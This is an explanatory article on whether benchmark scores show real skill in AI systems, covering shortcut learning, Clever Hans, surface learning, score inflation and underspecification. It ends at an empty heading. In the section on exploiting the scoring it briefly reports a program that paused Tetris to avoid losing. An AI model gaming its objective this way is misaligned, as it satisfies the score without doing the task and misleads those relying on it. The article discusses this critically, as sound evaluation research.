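# Does a high score show that an AI system has learned the intended skill?

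## What it means to learn the intended skill

In machine learning, developers adjust a computer system to examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. They pick something they can measure, such as the share of pictures the system labels correctly, adjust the system until that number is high, and then measure it again on examples they held back. This measure is called a proxy objective because it stands in for an ability that is harder to measure, such as recognising objects or following an argument. That ability is the intended skill, which is what the designers of a task or test want the system to be able to do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems.

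A system can score well on the proxy objective without having the intended skill. Psychologists and teachers saw this problem in rats and students before computer scientists saw it in machines, but it matters more now that benchmark scores shape what scientists and the public expect of AI. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that such a score is an inference, though people usually present it as a direct measurement. Anyone who treats it as evidence of a capability has already assumed something about what having that capability involves.

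### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, showed the problem with a deliberately simple example. They trained a plain three-layer neural network, a system of layered, adjustable units, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures that followed the same pattern. When position no longer matched category, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to sort the pictures by position.

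A decision rule is the mapping from input to answer that a system has learned. At least three decision rules fit the star-and-moon pictures. A system could classify them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Pixel count and position are cues, which are features of the input that predict the right answer but are not what the task is about.

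Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four nested sets. The largest contains every possible rule, including ones that fail even on the training pictures. For example, a system could answer "star" whenever it detects a white pixel, but moons contain white pixels too. The second set contains only the rules that fit the training data. Some of these overfit, meaning that they give the right answer on the training pictures and the wrong one on new pictures, as a rule that merely stored each picture with its label would. The third set contains the rules that also pass a same-distribution test, which comes from the same source as the training data. Developers usually make such a test by splitting a single collection of examples at random, and the literature calls it i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Rules based on shape, pixel count and position all pass it. The smallest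 set contains the intended solution, which keeps working when the pictures change in ways that people consider irrelevant. A shortcut is a rule that passes the usual test but fails where the intended skill would succeed.

To tell a shortcut from the intended rule, a tester needs cases where the two give different answers. A shifted test, which differs systematically from the training data (the literature says out-of-distribution, or o.o.d.), can supply them. Scrambling the positions exposed this network's shortcut, but it would not have exposed a network that counted white pixels. That would take pictures with randomised sizes. Passing a shifted test therefore rules out particular shortcuts but leaves open any that the tester did not think of. Testers can also use a partial-input test, which removes information that the intended solution needs. If a tester replaced each star and moon with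 an identical white disc at its original position, a network that still produced the right labels could not be using shape.

The training pictures do not show whether shape or position is the right basis for an answer. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the argument by three of the same researchers, notes that both are valid solutions under the training set-up, though people have a strong intuition in favour of shape. A network's design can steer it towards one rule or another. A convolutional network, for example, looks for the same small patterns all over a picture, so it could not have taken the position shortcut. But that does not make shape the *intended* rule. If the pictures had come from a control panel where the place of a lamp carried the meaning, position would have been the intended skill.

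People's purposes determine the intended rule, and those purposes need not include copying people. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine the aim may be to do better than human judgement. They add that hardly anyone can write down the intended solution to a complex problem, which is why developers turn to learning from examples in the first place. An evaluator therefore has no specification to compare the learned rule with, and has to argue from evidence.

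### Performance and competence

Linguistics had terms for this gap long before there were benchmarks. Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it in actual situations. Memory limits and distraction affect real speech, which is full of false starts and changes of plan. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an idealised speaker free of these problems, so a linguist has to infer the underlying system of rules from imperfect speech.

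In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applied to machines the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does. In AI testing, competence is the intended skill, and performance is what the system does on a given test, usually reported as a score. Chomsky was mostly concerned with performance that falls short of competence. Firestone describes mismatches in both directions for machines: a person and a machine may perform alike for different underlying reasons, or perform differently although their competence is similar.

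Educational testing has a model that assigns probabilities to both mismatches, and Jo and Wilson propose it as one candidate theory for AI evaluation. In this model, each question requires certain skills. A test-taker who has them still answers incorrectly with probability *s*, the "slip". A test-taker who lacks them still answers correctly with probability *g*, the "guess", which covers shortcuts as well as luck. By Bayes' rule, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the test-taker has the skills by (1 − *s*)/*g*.

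More questions of the same kind make luck a less likely explanation for a high score, but they don't help rule out a shortcut. Suppose that skilled test-takers get 5% of questions wrong and that unskilled ones pick blindly among four options, so that *g* is 25%. One right answer then multiplies the odds that a test-taker is skilled by 3.8. Ten right answers in a row, if the guesses are independent, multiply them by more than 600,000. If the unskilled test-taker instead has a shortcut that works on 95% of the questions, each right answer multiplies the odds by 1, so even ten thousand right answers leave them unchanged.

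Jo and Wilson make a related objection to using such models unchanged. Theories built for human test-takers treat mistakes as random, whereas the errors of AI systems vary systematically with the wording of a question, the software settings and the surrounding context. Nearly every benchmark reports an average over many questions, but averaging does not remove errors that consistently push scores in the same direction.

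### What counts as a capability

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how language models come to reason, counts a question as within a model's capability if the model solves it with at least a set probability. This threshold separates stable ability from lucky guesses, but a model can also meet it by using a dependable shortcut instead of the intended skill.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) think that most practitioners hold some version of the view that a model can do something if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds at it. They object with the example of Kevin, who sorts Ming dynasty vases from forgeries and gets a wide range of them right. His right answers would not show that he can detect a forgery if he had seen all these vases before, with their labels, and remembered them,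 or if he were separating worn vases from well-kept ones in a collection where the worn ones happened to be the fakes. Nor would they show it if he were lucky, though luck becomes harder to believe as his successes increase.

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if, in some set of circumstances, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". The quotation marks are theirs, and the word implies no will or intention. A model tries to add, in this sense, when adding is the best explanation of its output. To test for this, they check that the output changes when the task changes and stays the same when only irrelevant details do. A model that answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34 should give a different answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if the question asks for "the sum of" the two numbers. If the user has told the model to reply 57 to everything, it will get the original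 question right but fail the first check. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail these checks and measures how reliably the model succeeds on the rest. If few are left, the evaluator should be wary of drawing any conclusion.

This definition is a clear improvement on counting right answers because it requires a search for shortcuts. Its weak point is the checks, as Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so there is nothing irrelevant to vary. Two different abilities might also produce the same behaviour in all circumstances, and no behavioural test could then tell them apart. Harding and Sharadin accept that an evaluator may have to look inside the model to settle what best explains its output.

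They also argue that using a shortcut does not always mean lacking the skill. If Kevin had a rule of thumb that gave the right answer on *every* vase, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries by using it. A crude method counts against the skill only if it fails in some cases where the skill would succeed. How far to look for such cases depends on what the skill is for. An auction house that handles only vases Kevin has already seen can safely employ him, although he lacks the general ability. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, likewise treat abilities as dispositions to succeed, and want evaluations to suit the domain in which a system operates.

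How reliable a model must be also depends on the purpose of the test. One correct sum doesn't show that a model can do arithmetic, but a single success at a harmful task may be cause for concern. The test also needs construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Testing Kevin on Yuan dynasty vases shows how well he can spot Ming forgeries only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike.

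### Three ways to score without the skill

Apart from luck, a system can score highly without the intended skill by using a learned shortcut, remembering an answer or exploiting the scoring. The distinction matters because a check that exposes one of these may miss another.

A learned shortcut is a general rule that also works on new examples from the same source, so testing on those examples does not expose it. The evaluator has to use examples where the shortcut and the intended skill give different answers, or find out by other means how the system reached its answer.

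A system can answer a question from memory without having learned any rule about the task. Language models learn from vast quantities of text, which can include benchmark questions or their answers. This is called contamination. A fresh question from the same source is enough to rule out memorized answers, provided it is really fresh, because a system that has only stored answers has none for it. Rewording an old question is a weaker check. Harding and Sharadin concede that it is unclear how much rewording is needed before a system can no longer answer correctly from memory.

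A system exploits the scoring when it satisfies the scoring rule as written without doing the task. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing instead of learning to play. The fault was in the proxy objective, which counted a frozen game as a game not lost. Testing the program on new boards would not have exposed the problem, because pausing puts off defeat on any board, so someone had to look at what the program was doing.

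### Having the skill and failing the test

A low score can also mislead. Babies drop their toys with no apparent concern for where they will land, and an observer might conclude that they do not know that unsupported things fall. Firestone attributes the dropping to poor control of their hands. A measure that did not depend on the hands reversed the observer's conclusion. When psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, the infants stared measurably longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

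A language model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Harding and Sharadin cite work in which scores on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles rose significantly when researchers changed only how the text was split into pieces before it reached the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, describes models that cannot reply in the format a test demands because they have had no training in answering questions. Such a model may still show the ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, but a grader who reads only the reply would mark it as a failure. The textbook warns against reading human abilities into a model's output too readily, and also against dismissing an ability because the model did not reach it in a recognisably human way.

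It is harder to show that a model lacks a capability than to show that it has one. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if there is *some* set of circumstances in which it reliably succeeds when it tries, so a sceptic can answer any failure by proposing another set. An evaluator can respond by removing the most likely obstacle and testing again. For example, chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers do not learn to speak, but that might be because of their vocal tracts. So researchers placed a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Firestone writes that one might feel safer concluding that chimpanzees lack the competence for language after seeing this failure without the vocal obstacle.

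## Animals and students who scored well without the skill

### Clever Hans

Nim Chimpsky failed to learn syntax even after researchers had removed the most likely obstacle. Some seventy years earlier, a horse called Hans had succeeded at almost everything people asked of him. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him much as one would teach a schoolchild. By 1904 Hans appeared to add, work with fractions, read, spell, name musical notes and give the day of the week for a date, answering mostly by tapping a hoof. Von Osten showed him around Germany and never charged admission. That September a commission of thirteen people, among them a vet, a circus manager and several schoolteachers, concluded that there was no trickery. Hans also answered questions from other people, which made a secret code between him and von Osten unlikely.

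The psychologist Carl Stumpf, who had led the commission, left the rest of the investigation to his assistant, Oskar Pfungst. *Clever Hans* (1907) describes how Pfungst put up a canvas tent in von Osten's courtyard and tested each kind of question both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. He alternated the two conditions so that nobody could blame the wrong answers on the horse being tired or unsettled.

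| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the number shown on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Find the placard with a given word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both. Hans got 3 sums right this way, and 29 when the men repeated each sum knowing the total.

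Making sure that nobody present knew the answer was harder than it sounds. In a calendar test, Hans gave the right weekday for 4 dates out of 14. The horse's keeper, who was present, later said he had known the weekdays for those dates, which were only about a week away. When Pfungst asked about more distant dates, the keeper could not work out the weekdays, and Hans got them wrong too.

Hans evidently needed some cue from a person who knew the answer. To find out which sense he was using, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans got 89% of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he could not. In another 11 trials, he strained and pulled to see the questioner, and nobody could be sure whether he had succeeded.

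In an earlier series with smaller blinders, Hans got 24% right when he definitely could not see the questioner, 82% when he could, and 72% in 39 doubtful trials. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as ones in which the horse could not see. Counted that way, Hans was right slightly more than half the time without seeing the questioner, so he would seem not to need his eyes. A test that only partly removes a cue can therefore make it seem that the learner does not use it.

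The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, and he stopped. Pfungst saw the same movements in everyone who got good answers from the horse. He also reported that he could make Hans fail by suppressing them, and could get any number he liked by making them on purpose. To check that the jerk was not a reaction to the horse stopping, one observer timed the questioner with a stopwatch while another timed the hoof. The jerk came first in nearly all the trials with two of the questioners, but the timings for von Osten were much less clear.

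Von Osten had a different theory, that Hans could hear questions spoken only inwardly, and his own experiments seemed to confirm it. When he blocked the horse's ears, or covered his own mouth and nose, Hans got 19 of 20 questions wrong. When he blocked the sound badly on purpose, Hans got all 28 right. These results matched von Osten's prediction, but he knew which result to expect on each trial, and the horse was watching him. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans answered some questions correctly with his hearing supposedly blocked, and did just as well when nobody had asked him a question, even inwardly.

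Hans's rule was roughly "tap until the questioner's head moves". It needs no arithmetic, and it works for any question that can be answered by tapping, as long as the questioner knows the answer. Fractions, spelling and music were therefore all the same task to him. Each new subject improved his reputation, but his right answers were no further evidence that he understood it. Machine learning researchers still use the term "Clever Hans effect" when a model gets right answers from a cue that its developers overlooked.

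Pfungst's figures show that Hans's right answers came from the questioner and so had never been evidence of arithmetic. His conclusion that Hans could not read, count or calculate goes slightly further than that. Hans could earn carrots by watching the questioner's head, so he did not need to count, even if he could have learned to. Finding out whether a horse could learn would have required training one from the start with nobody in view. Still, Hans had been through von Osten's long course of lessons, and his 3 right sums out of 31 give no reason to think he had learned any addition.

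### Rats, paint and Morgan's Canon

A similar story about rats has much weaker support. As Geirhos and colleagues tell it, rats learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by telling apart subtly different colours on its walls. This was surprising because rats have at best rather crude colour vision. The rats were in fact smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. The source is a personal communication from the psychologist Nicholas Rawlins to one of the paper's authors in the early 1990s, confirmed by email in 2019. Unlike the Hans case, the story has no published trial counts to examine, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence.

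It does illustrate an assumption that people easily make without noticing. They solve a colour maze by looking, so they suppose a rat that solves it must be looking too. Geirhos and colleagues call this the "same strategy" assumption and find it in deep learning as well. If a network recognises objects as well as people do, it seems natural to think that it also uses the objects' shapes.

Under Morgan's Canon, a traditional safeguard in animal psychology named after the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it adequately. Geirhos and colleagues propose a version for machine learning, under which researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning is an adequate explanation. They add that neural networks may well be able to acquire such abilities, but they object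 to inferring an ability from the score alone.

Critics usually reply that the canon guards against only one kind of mistake. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the opposite mistake "anthropodenial", a refusal to see humanlike traits in animals that have them. He argued that when closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes are at work. That argument rests on common descent, so it gives little support for the same assumption about machines. The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026) make a case that does apply to language models. They argue that people can underrate a model by overlooking some side obstacle that made it fail, or by dismissing its method because humans do not work that way.

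Both sides have a point, and the canon is most useful as a reason to do an experiment. A sceptic who treats it as settling the question can dismiss any evidence, since one can always imagine a cue that nobody has found yet. Pfungst avoided this by accepting, before he tested Hans, that right answers to questions nobody present could answer would show independent thinking and justify all of von Osten's claims.

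### Surface learning

Students can also meet a test's demands in a way their teachers did not intend. Marton and Säljö asked Swedish university students to read long prose passages, then questioned them about what the passages meant and how they had read them. In *On Qualitative Differences in Learning* (1976), they sorted the students by what they had taken the text to say, instead of by how much they remembered. Differences in understanding went with differences in reading, which Marton and Säljö called surface-level and deep-level processing. Rhem (1995), in *Deep and Surface Approaches to Learning*, describes the surface readers as looking for facts they expected to be tested on rather than for the meaning of the text.

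*The Experience of Learning*, a book that discusses the original experiment, describes two ways to find out what a student does with a text. A researcher can infer it from what the student remembers and understands, or ask the student to describe the process. Marton asked the students. The experiments concerned one reading task, and researchers only later applied the distinction to students' everyday studying.

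Geirhos and colleagues treat surface learning as the human counterpart of a shortcut. In their invented example, a pupil named Bob memorizes a history chapter and does well on an exam when asked how many elephants Hannibal had. His classmate Alice, who has spent weeks trying to understand the period, does badly. The researchers say that surface learning helps performance on typical multiple-choice exams, and that essay questions discourage it.

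The research behind this supports a more limited claim. Scouller (1998), in *The influence of assessment method on students' learning approaches*, gave questionnaires to 206 second-year education students who had taken a multiple-choice exam and written an essay for the same course. They were more likely to report surface approaches for the exam and deep ones for the essay. Students who reported deep strategies for the exam tended to do worse on it, as did those who reported surface strategies for the essay. This fits Alice's story well but is less clear about Bob's. A student can use both kinds of strategy, or neither, so worse exam results with deep strategies don't imply better results with surface ones. The data are also correlations based on self-reports, so they cannot show that rote learning raised anyone's mark.

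The advice to set essays also needs a qualification. *The Influence of Assessment on Student Learning* (Scouller, 2000) reviews three studies that compared a coursework essay with a multiple-choice exam, a short-answer exam and an essay exam. Students used surface approaches more for all three exams than for the coursework. In the last study both tasks were essays, so the difference must have come from something else about exams, such as the time limit or having to work from memory. One student who preferred the essay exam said it took much less preparation because lecture notes were enough. Changing the form of a question may do little to discourage surface approaches if students can still do well enough with memorised material.

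### Benny's rules

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) examines one pupil closely. Benny was twelve and had followed a course called Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI) since second grade. Pupils worked alone through written exercises and needed at least 80% to pass the test on each skill. Benny had completed more units than most of his class, and his teacher considered him one of her best pupils in mathematics. Erlwanger was visiting to help struggling children, and talked to Benny only because he was willing.

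Benny had his own way of writing a fraction as a decimal. He added the top number to the bottom one and put in a decimal point. For 2/10 he worked out 2 + 10 = 12 and wrote 1.2, although the right answer is 0.2. The same method gave him 1.5 for 5/10 and 8.00 for 400/400. When Erlwanger asked him about 4/11 and then 11/4, Benny answered 1.5 both times and saw nothing wrong with that.

Benny's rule for adding decimals is more instructive because it is nearly right. He added the digits as whole numbers, then gave the answer as many decimal places as the numbers in the question had in total. He answered .07 to .3 + .4, because each number has one decimal place. This is the correct way to place the point in multiplication, so he got the right answer, .024, to .2 × .3 × .4. If he had done only multiplication exercises, nobody could have told his understanding from a good pupil's.

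The course gave him other ways to reach the pass mark. In many exercises, he had to fill in a blank after a worked example, and Erlwanger watched him trace over the example and then rush through the rest by following its pattern. When he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to match. An assistant checked his work against an answer key and handed it straight back to him, so his teacher learned of a problem only if he raised it.

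The marking even reinforced Benny's mistakes. The key had only one answer to each question, so he lost the mark if he wrote 2/4 where the key had 1/2, although he knew they were the same number. He concluded that answers marked wrong were often right answers in another form, "no matter what the key says". For example, he thought that 2 + .3 made .5 as a decimal and 2.3 if one did it with pictures. Being marked wrong could therefore no longer show him that a rule was mistaken. He called the search for the answers his teacher wanted a "wild goose chase".

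Erlwanger gave Benny remedial lessons twice a week for eight weeks, and by the end Benny seemed to know what he was doing. Five weeks later, Benny correctly wrote 29/10 as 2.9 and 8/100 as .08. He still said that .3 + .4 was .07, though he now gave 3/10 + 4/10 as .7 and saw no conflict between the two answers. But he was troubled when he added heights measured with a tape measure. He was 157.5 cm tall and his friend was 145.5 cm, and he knew that the total was 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30. The measurements let him check his answer without the answer key, and he began looking for an explanation.

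Erlwanger studied only one child, so his study cannot show how many others passed in the same way. He blamed the design of the course but did not compare Benny with a similar pupil from an ordinary class, and he allowed that other factors probably contributed. Still, one child is enough to disprove the course's assumption that a pupil who passed the tests had mastered the skills they covered, because Benny passed without mastering them. An adult discovered this by asking him how he got his answers.

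### When the score becomes the goal

A whole school system can adjust its teaching to a test, much as Benny adjusted his answers to a key. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, studied a large American school district that had replaced one standardised test with another. The average mathematics score of third-grade pupils fell by about half a school year when the new test came in, and returned to the old level over the next four years. The researchers then gave the old test to a random sample of classes. These pupils scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when the district still used that test.

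The study is persuasive because researchers gave the old test again after schools had switched to the new one. Scores on the old test fell once schools stopped preparing for it, while scores on the new one rose. A harder new test could explain an initial drop in scores, but not this later pattern. Teachers and pupils had probably become familiar with the particular content and question types of whichever test was in use. Researchers call this score inflation, meaning that scores rise more than the skill the test is supposed to measure. Pupils may still have learned something, but part of the gain did not carry over to another test of the same subject.

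The social scientist Donald Campbell had described the general problem in the 1970s. Under what is now called Campbell's law, the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt that number, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Hans's shortcut was there from the start, and nobody was trying to raise the horse's score by illegitimate means. In the school district, however, the test had probably been a better measure before so much depended on it, which shows that a test can lose validity even when its questions stay the same.

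### Practice scores with a chatbot

Outside help can also raise a score while the skill stays the same or gets worse. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems, then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised.

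The researchers varied only the practice period, and assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. Some students had their textbooks and notes. Others also had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, set up much like the ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had a tutor built on the same model, with the correct solutions and common student mistakes in its instructions, which also told it to give hints and hold back the answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the control group's average scores and the estimated effect of each tool. Adding them together gives these results, out of 100:

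| Condition during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor that gives hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores. Practice scores were therefore a bad guide to learning in both groups. The 17% figure is imprecise, since given the standard error, the plain chatbot could plausibly have lowered exam scores by about 1 to 10 points.

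Bastani and colleagues suspect that students used the chatbot as a "crutch" and skipped the work that would have taught them something. The students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" Another possible explanation is that the chatbot taught students mistakes, but the researchers think this is less likely. When they asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time, and students who used it did much worse on the practice problems it often got wrong. But its errors of logic, which were far more common than its arithmetic errors, had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems.

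The students misjudged how they had done. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better. This suggests that a learner's confidence is weak evidence of the skill, at least soon after help of this kind.

Whether the practice score was misleading depends on the intended skill. The score fairly measured how well students could solve those problems with a chatbot, which may be what matters for some jobs. But the school wanted to teach students to solve them alone, and the score did not measure that. The exam came right after practice, so the experiment gives little evidence of what students would remember months later.

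A larger trial shows that the problem is not limited to chatbots. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students who practised mathematics on a computer. They tested several features, including a mastery rule, which descends from the pass mark in Benny's course. The rule increased the share of students who got three answers right in a row but did not improve results on a later test by itself. The most encouraging later results came from combining the rule with an AI tutor that helped students after a mistake, but Oreopoulos and colleagues describe even those gains as only marginally significant and concentrated in material that the students had practised.

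### Where the comparison with machines breaks down

These cases make it plausible that a machine could score well without the intended skill. They are a less reliable guide to how it would do so, because a test made for people depends on knowledge about people. An examiner can use thirty questions to judge fairly well whether a person knows a whole subject, because someone who can answer those thirty can usually answer the rest, and because people who lack the skill tend to make mistakes that teachers have seen before. A teacher who saw Benny's odd answer of .07 could ask him about it and soon work out how he got it.

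A machine may fail in ways that an examiner wouldn't think to test. For example, language models sometimes define a concept correctly and then misuse it, as a later section describes. Exams seldom check for this, since a student who can state and explain a definition can normally apply it at least to easy cases. A language model can also memorise far more text than a student can. An examiner can expose Bob's rote learning by asking about something outside the chapter he memorised, but may not know what was in a language model's training text.

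Low scores are also harder to interpret for machines than for students. People roughly agree on which tasks are easy, so a teacher can reasonably doubt that a student who fails an easy question could answer a hard one. The same doubt may not be justified for a machine, because tasks that are easy for people may not be easy for it.

The commission that examined Hans also went wrong by expecting something familiar. Its members knew horses, schools and circuses, and they looked for the signals that animal trainers were known to use. Stumpf told a newspaper afterwards that they had found "no tricks or aids of the traditional sort". He was right, because nobody had invented the cue and the people giving it did not know they were doing so.

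Machines are much easier to test under controlled conditions than horses or children. Pfungst had to contend with bad weather, crowds, an owner who kept interrupting and a horse that shied when the wind moved the tent. Erlwanger could not question Benny for weeks without changing how he thought about decimals. A tester with access to a fixed model can ask it the same question a thousand times from the same starting point, or change one word and ask again, although it is hard to know which word to change.

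## Theory: why a good score fits more than one learned rule

Before deciding what to change in a test, a tester can work out how much the test could reveal as it stands. Suppose two systems with different decision rules answer the same questions. Where they give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so those questions add the same amount to each score. Only the questions on which they disagree can separate the scores. Their accuracies can therefore differ by at most the share of questions on which they disagree. For two rules *f* and *g*, and a question *X* with correct answer *Y*:

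|P(*f*(*X*) = *Y*) − P(*g*(*X*) = *Y*)| ≤ P(*f*(*X*) ≠ *g*(*X*))

If two rules give different answers to 1% of a certain kind of question, their true accuracies on that kind of question differ by at most one percentage point, however long the test is. *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019), a paper on choosing which examples to label, defines disagreement without referring to correct answers, so a tester can measure it without an answer key.

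The gap between two scores is often much smaller than this limit, because disagreements can cancel out. Two students who each get 80 questions right out of 100 may have missed entirely different questions. If so, they disagree on 40 questions but have the same score. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) distinguishes another kind of disagreement, in which the two rules give different wrong answers. This kind doesn't affect the gap. Comparing two systems question by question can therefore reveal differences that their total scores don't show.

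### Grass and cows

Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that seem to recognise cows well but fail when the cow is on a beach. Most training pictures of cows also show grass, so grass is a good cue. A network may also label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the choice of test matters. Half the pictures show a cow and half show some other animal. In 95% of the pictures the background fits the pattern, with cows on grass and other animals elsewhere. One system answers "cow" whenever it detects grass, and another recognises cows perfectly.

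| Test | Grass detector's score | Perfect recogniser's score | Pictures on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pictures | 95% | 100% | 5% |
| Random backgrounds | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Reversed backgrounds | 5% | 100% | 95% |

The grass detector uses the same rule in every test, and only the pictures change. Its 5% on the reversed test is more informative than its 50% on the random one, because a system that had learned nothing would also get about half the pictures right. A score far below chance means that the system is following a cue that now predicts the wrong answer.

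Real recognisers make mistakes, so suppose one uses the animal's shape and is right 93% of the time on any background. It would score two points lower than the grass detector on the usual test. A developer who kept whichever system scored higher would discard it, even though it would score 43 points higher on random backgrounds.

### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule can measure the evidence from passing a whole test, as it did earlier for a single right answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a system with the intended skill passes the usual test with probability 0.95, a system with a shortcut passes with probability 0.90, and the evaluator starts out thinking the two equally likely. A pass multiplies the odds of skill by the likelihood ratio, 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. This raises the probability of skill from 50% to only 51%.

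Now suppose that on a shifted test the skilled system passes with probability 0.90 and the shortcut user with probability 0.05. The skilled system is slightly less likely to pass than before, but a pass now multiplies the odds of skill by 18 and raises its probability to 95%. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a study that weighs evidence about whether AI systems are conscious, counts a ratio of 1.5 as weak support, 8 as strong and 50 as overwhelming. On that scale, a pass on the usual test does not provide even weak support. If each pass were independent evidence, it would take 54 passes on the usual test to match one on the shifted test, but a shortcut's repeated successes are not independent.

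The 95% figure assumes that the system has either the skill or this particular shortcut, and not another shortcut that still works after the shift, as pixel-counting would with the stars and moons. It also assumes even starting odds. If nine in ten systems trained this way learn the shortcut, passing the shifted test raises the probability that a system has the skill from 10% to only 67%. An evaluator therefore needs some idea of how often training leads to a shortcut.

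### Models trained alike

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on test data from the same distribution as the training data. Which of these models it produces depends on arbitrary details.

One of their examples uses a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. In this model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others at the start, and *D* is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only that difference. If infections are growing at 0.1 a day, a β of 0.2 with a *D* of 10 days fits the data, and so does a β of 0.6 with a *D* of 2 days. The two forecasts are almost identical at first. But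 at the peak, about 15% of the population would be infected at once with the ten-day disease, and about 1.5% with the two-day disease.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image recognition by training 50 copies of a common network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values. They averaged 75.9% accuracy on the usual test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the usual test was not clearly related to its score on the pixelated photographs.

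Pairs of these networks disagreed on 16% of the usual photographs, although their scores were almost the same. They disagreed on 51% of the photographs in ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in more varied settings and positions.

D'Amour and colleagues found that copies trained in the same way failed to different degrees, which suggests that the usual test had left the choice of rule open. If grass had carried information that the animal itself did not, perhaps because many of the animals were blurred, the best-scoring rule would have had to use grass, and the copies should have failed in the same way.

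They found similar variation in how much models used one shortcut. They made 100 versions of the language model BERT, again differing only in random seeds, and trained them to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then tested the models on sentences in which the wording settles the answer, but a model might instead guess from the pronoun's gender and a person's job. They compared each model's gender associations for jobs with the actual share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions followed the stereotype much more closely than others with nearly the same score.

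Later work on language models found more consistency. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs of models with 14 million to 410 million adjustable numbers, and found that training went much the same way whatever the random seed, apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models' predictions about text. The predictions of models with different seeds became less alike during training, and only the larger models' predictions later became more alike again. A larger model may therefore depend less on its seed. But agreement between models is weak evidence of the intended skill, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

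Training many copies and keeping the one that does best on a shifted test may only select a copy that suits that particular test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined how often one can prove that small changes to an input will not alter a network's answer. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the copies' results on this measure were closely correlated between one test set and another, at 0.966 or higher, but for a dataset called Mars Frost the correlation fell as low as 0.311.

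### Why training often finds the shortcut

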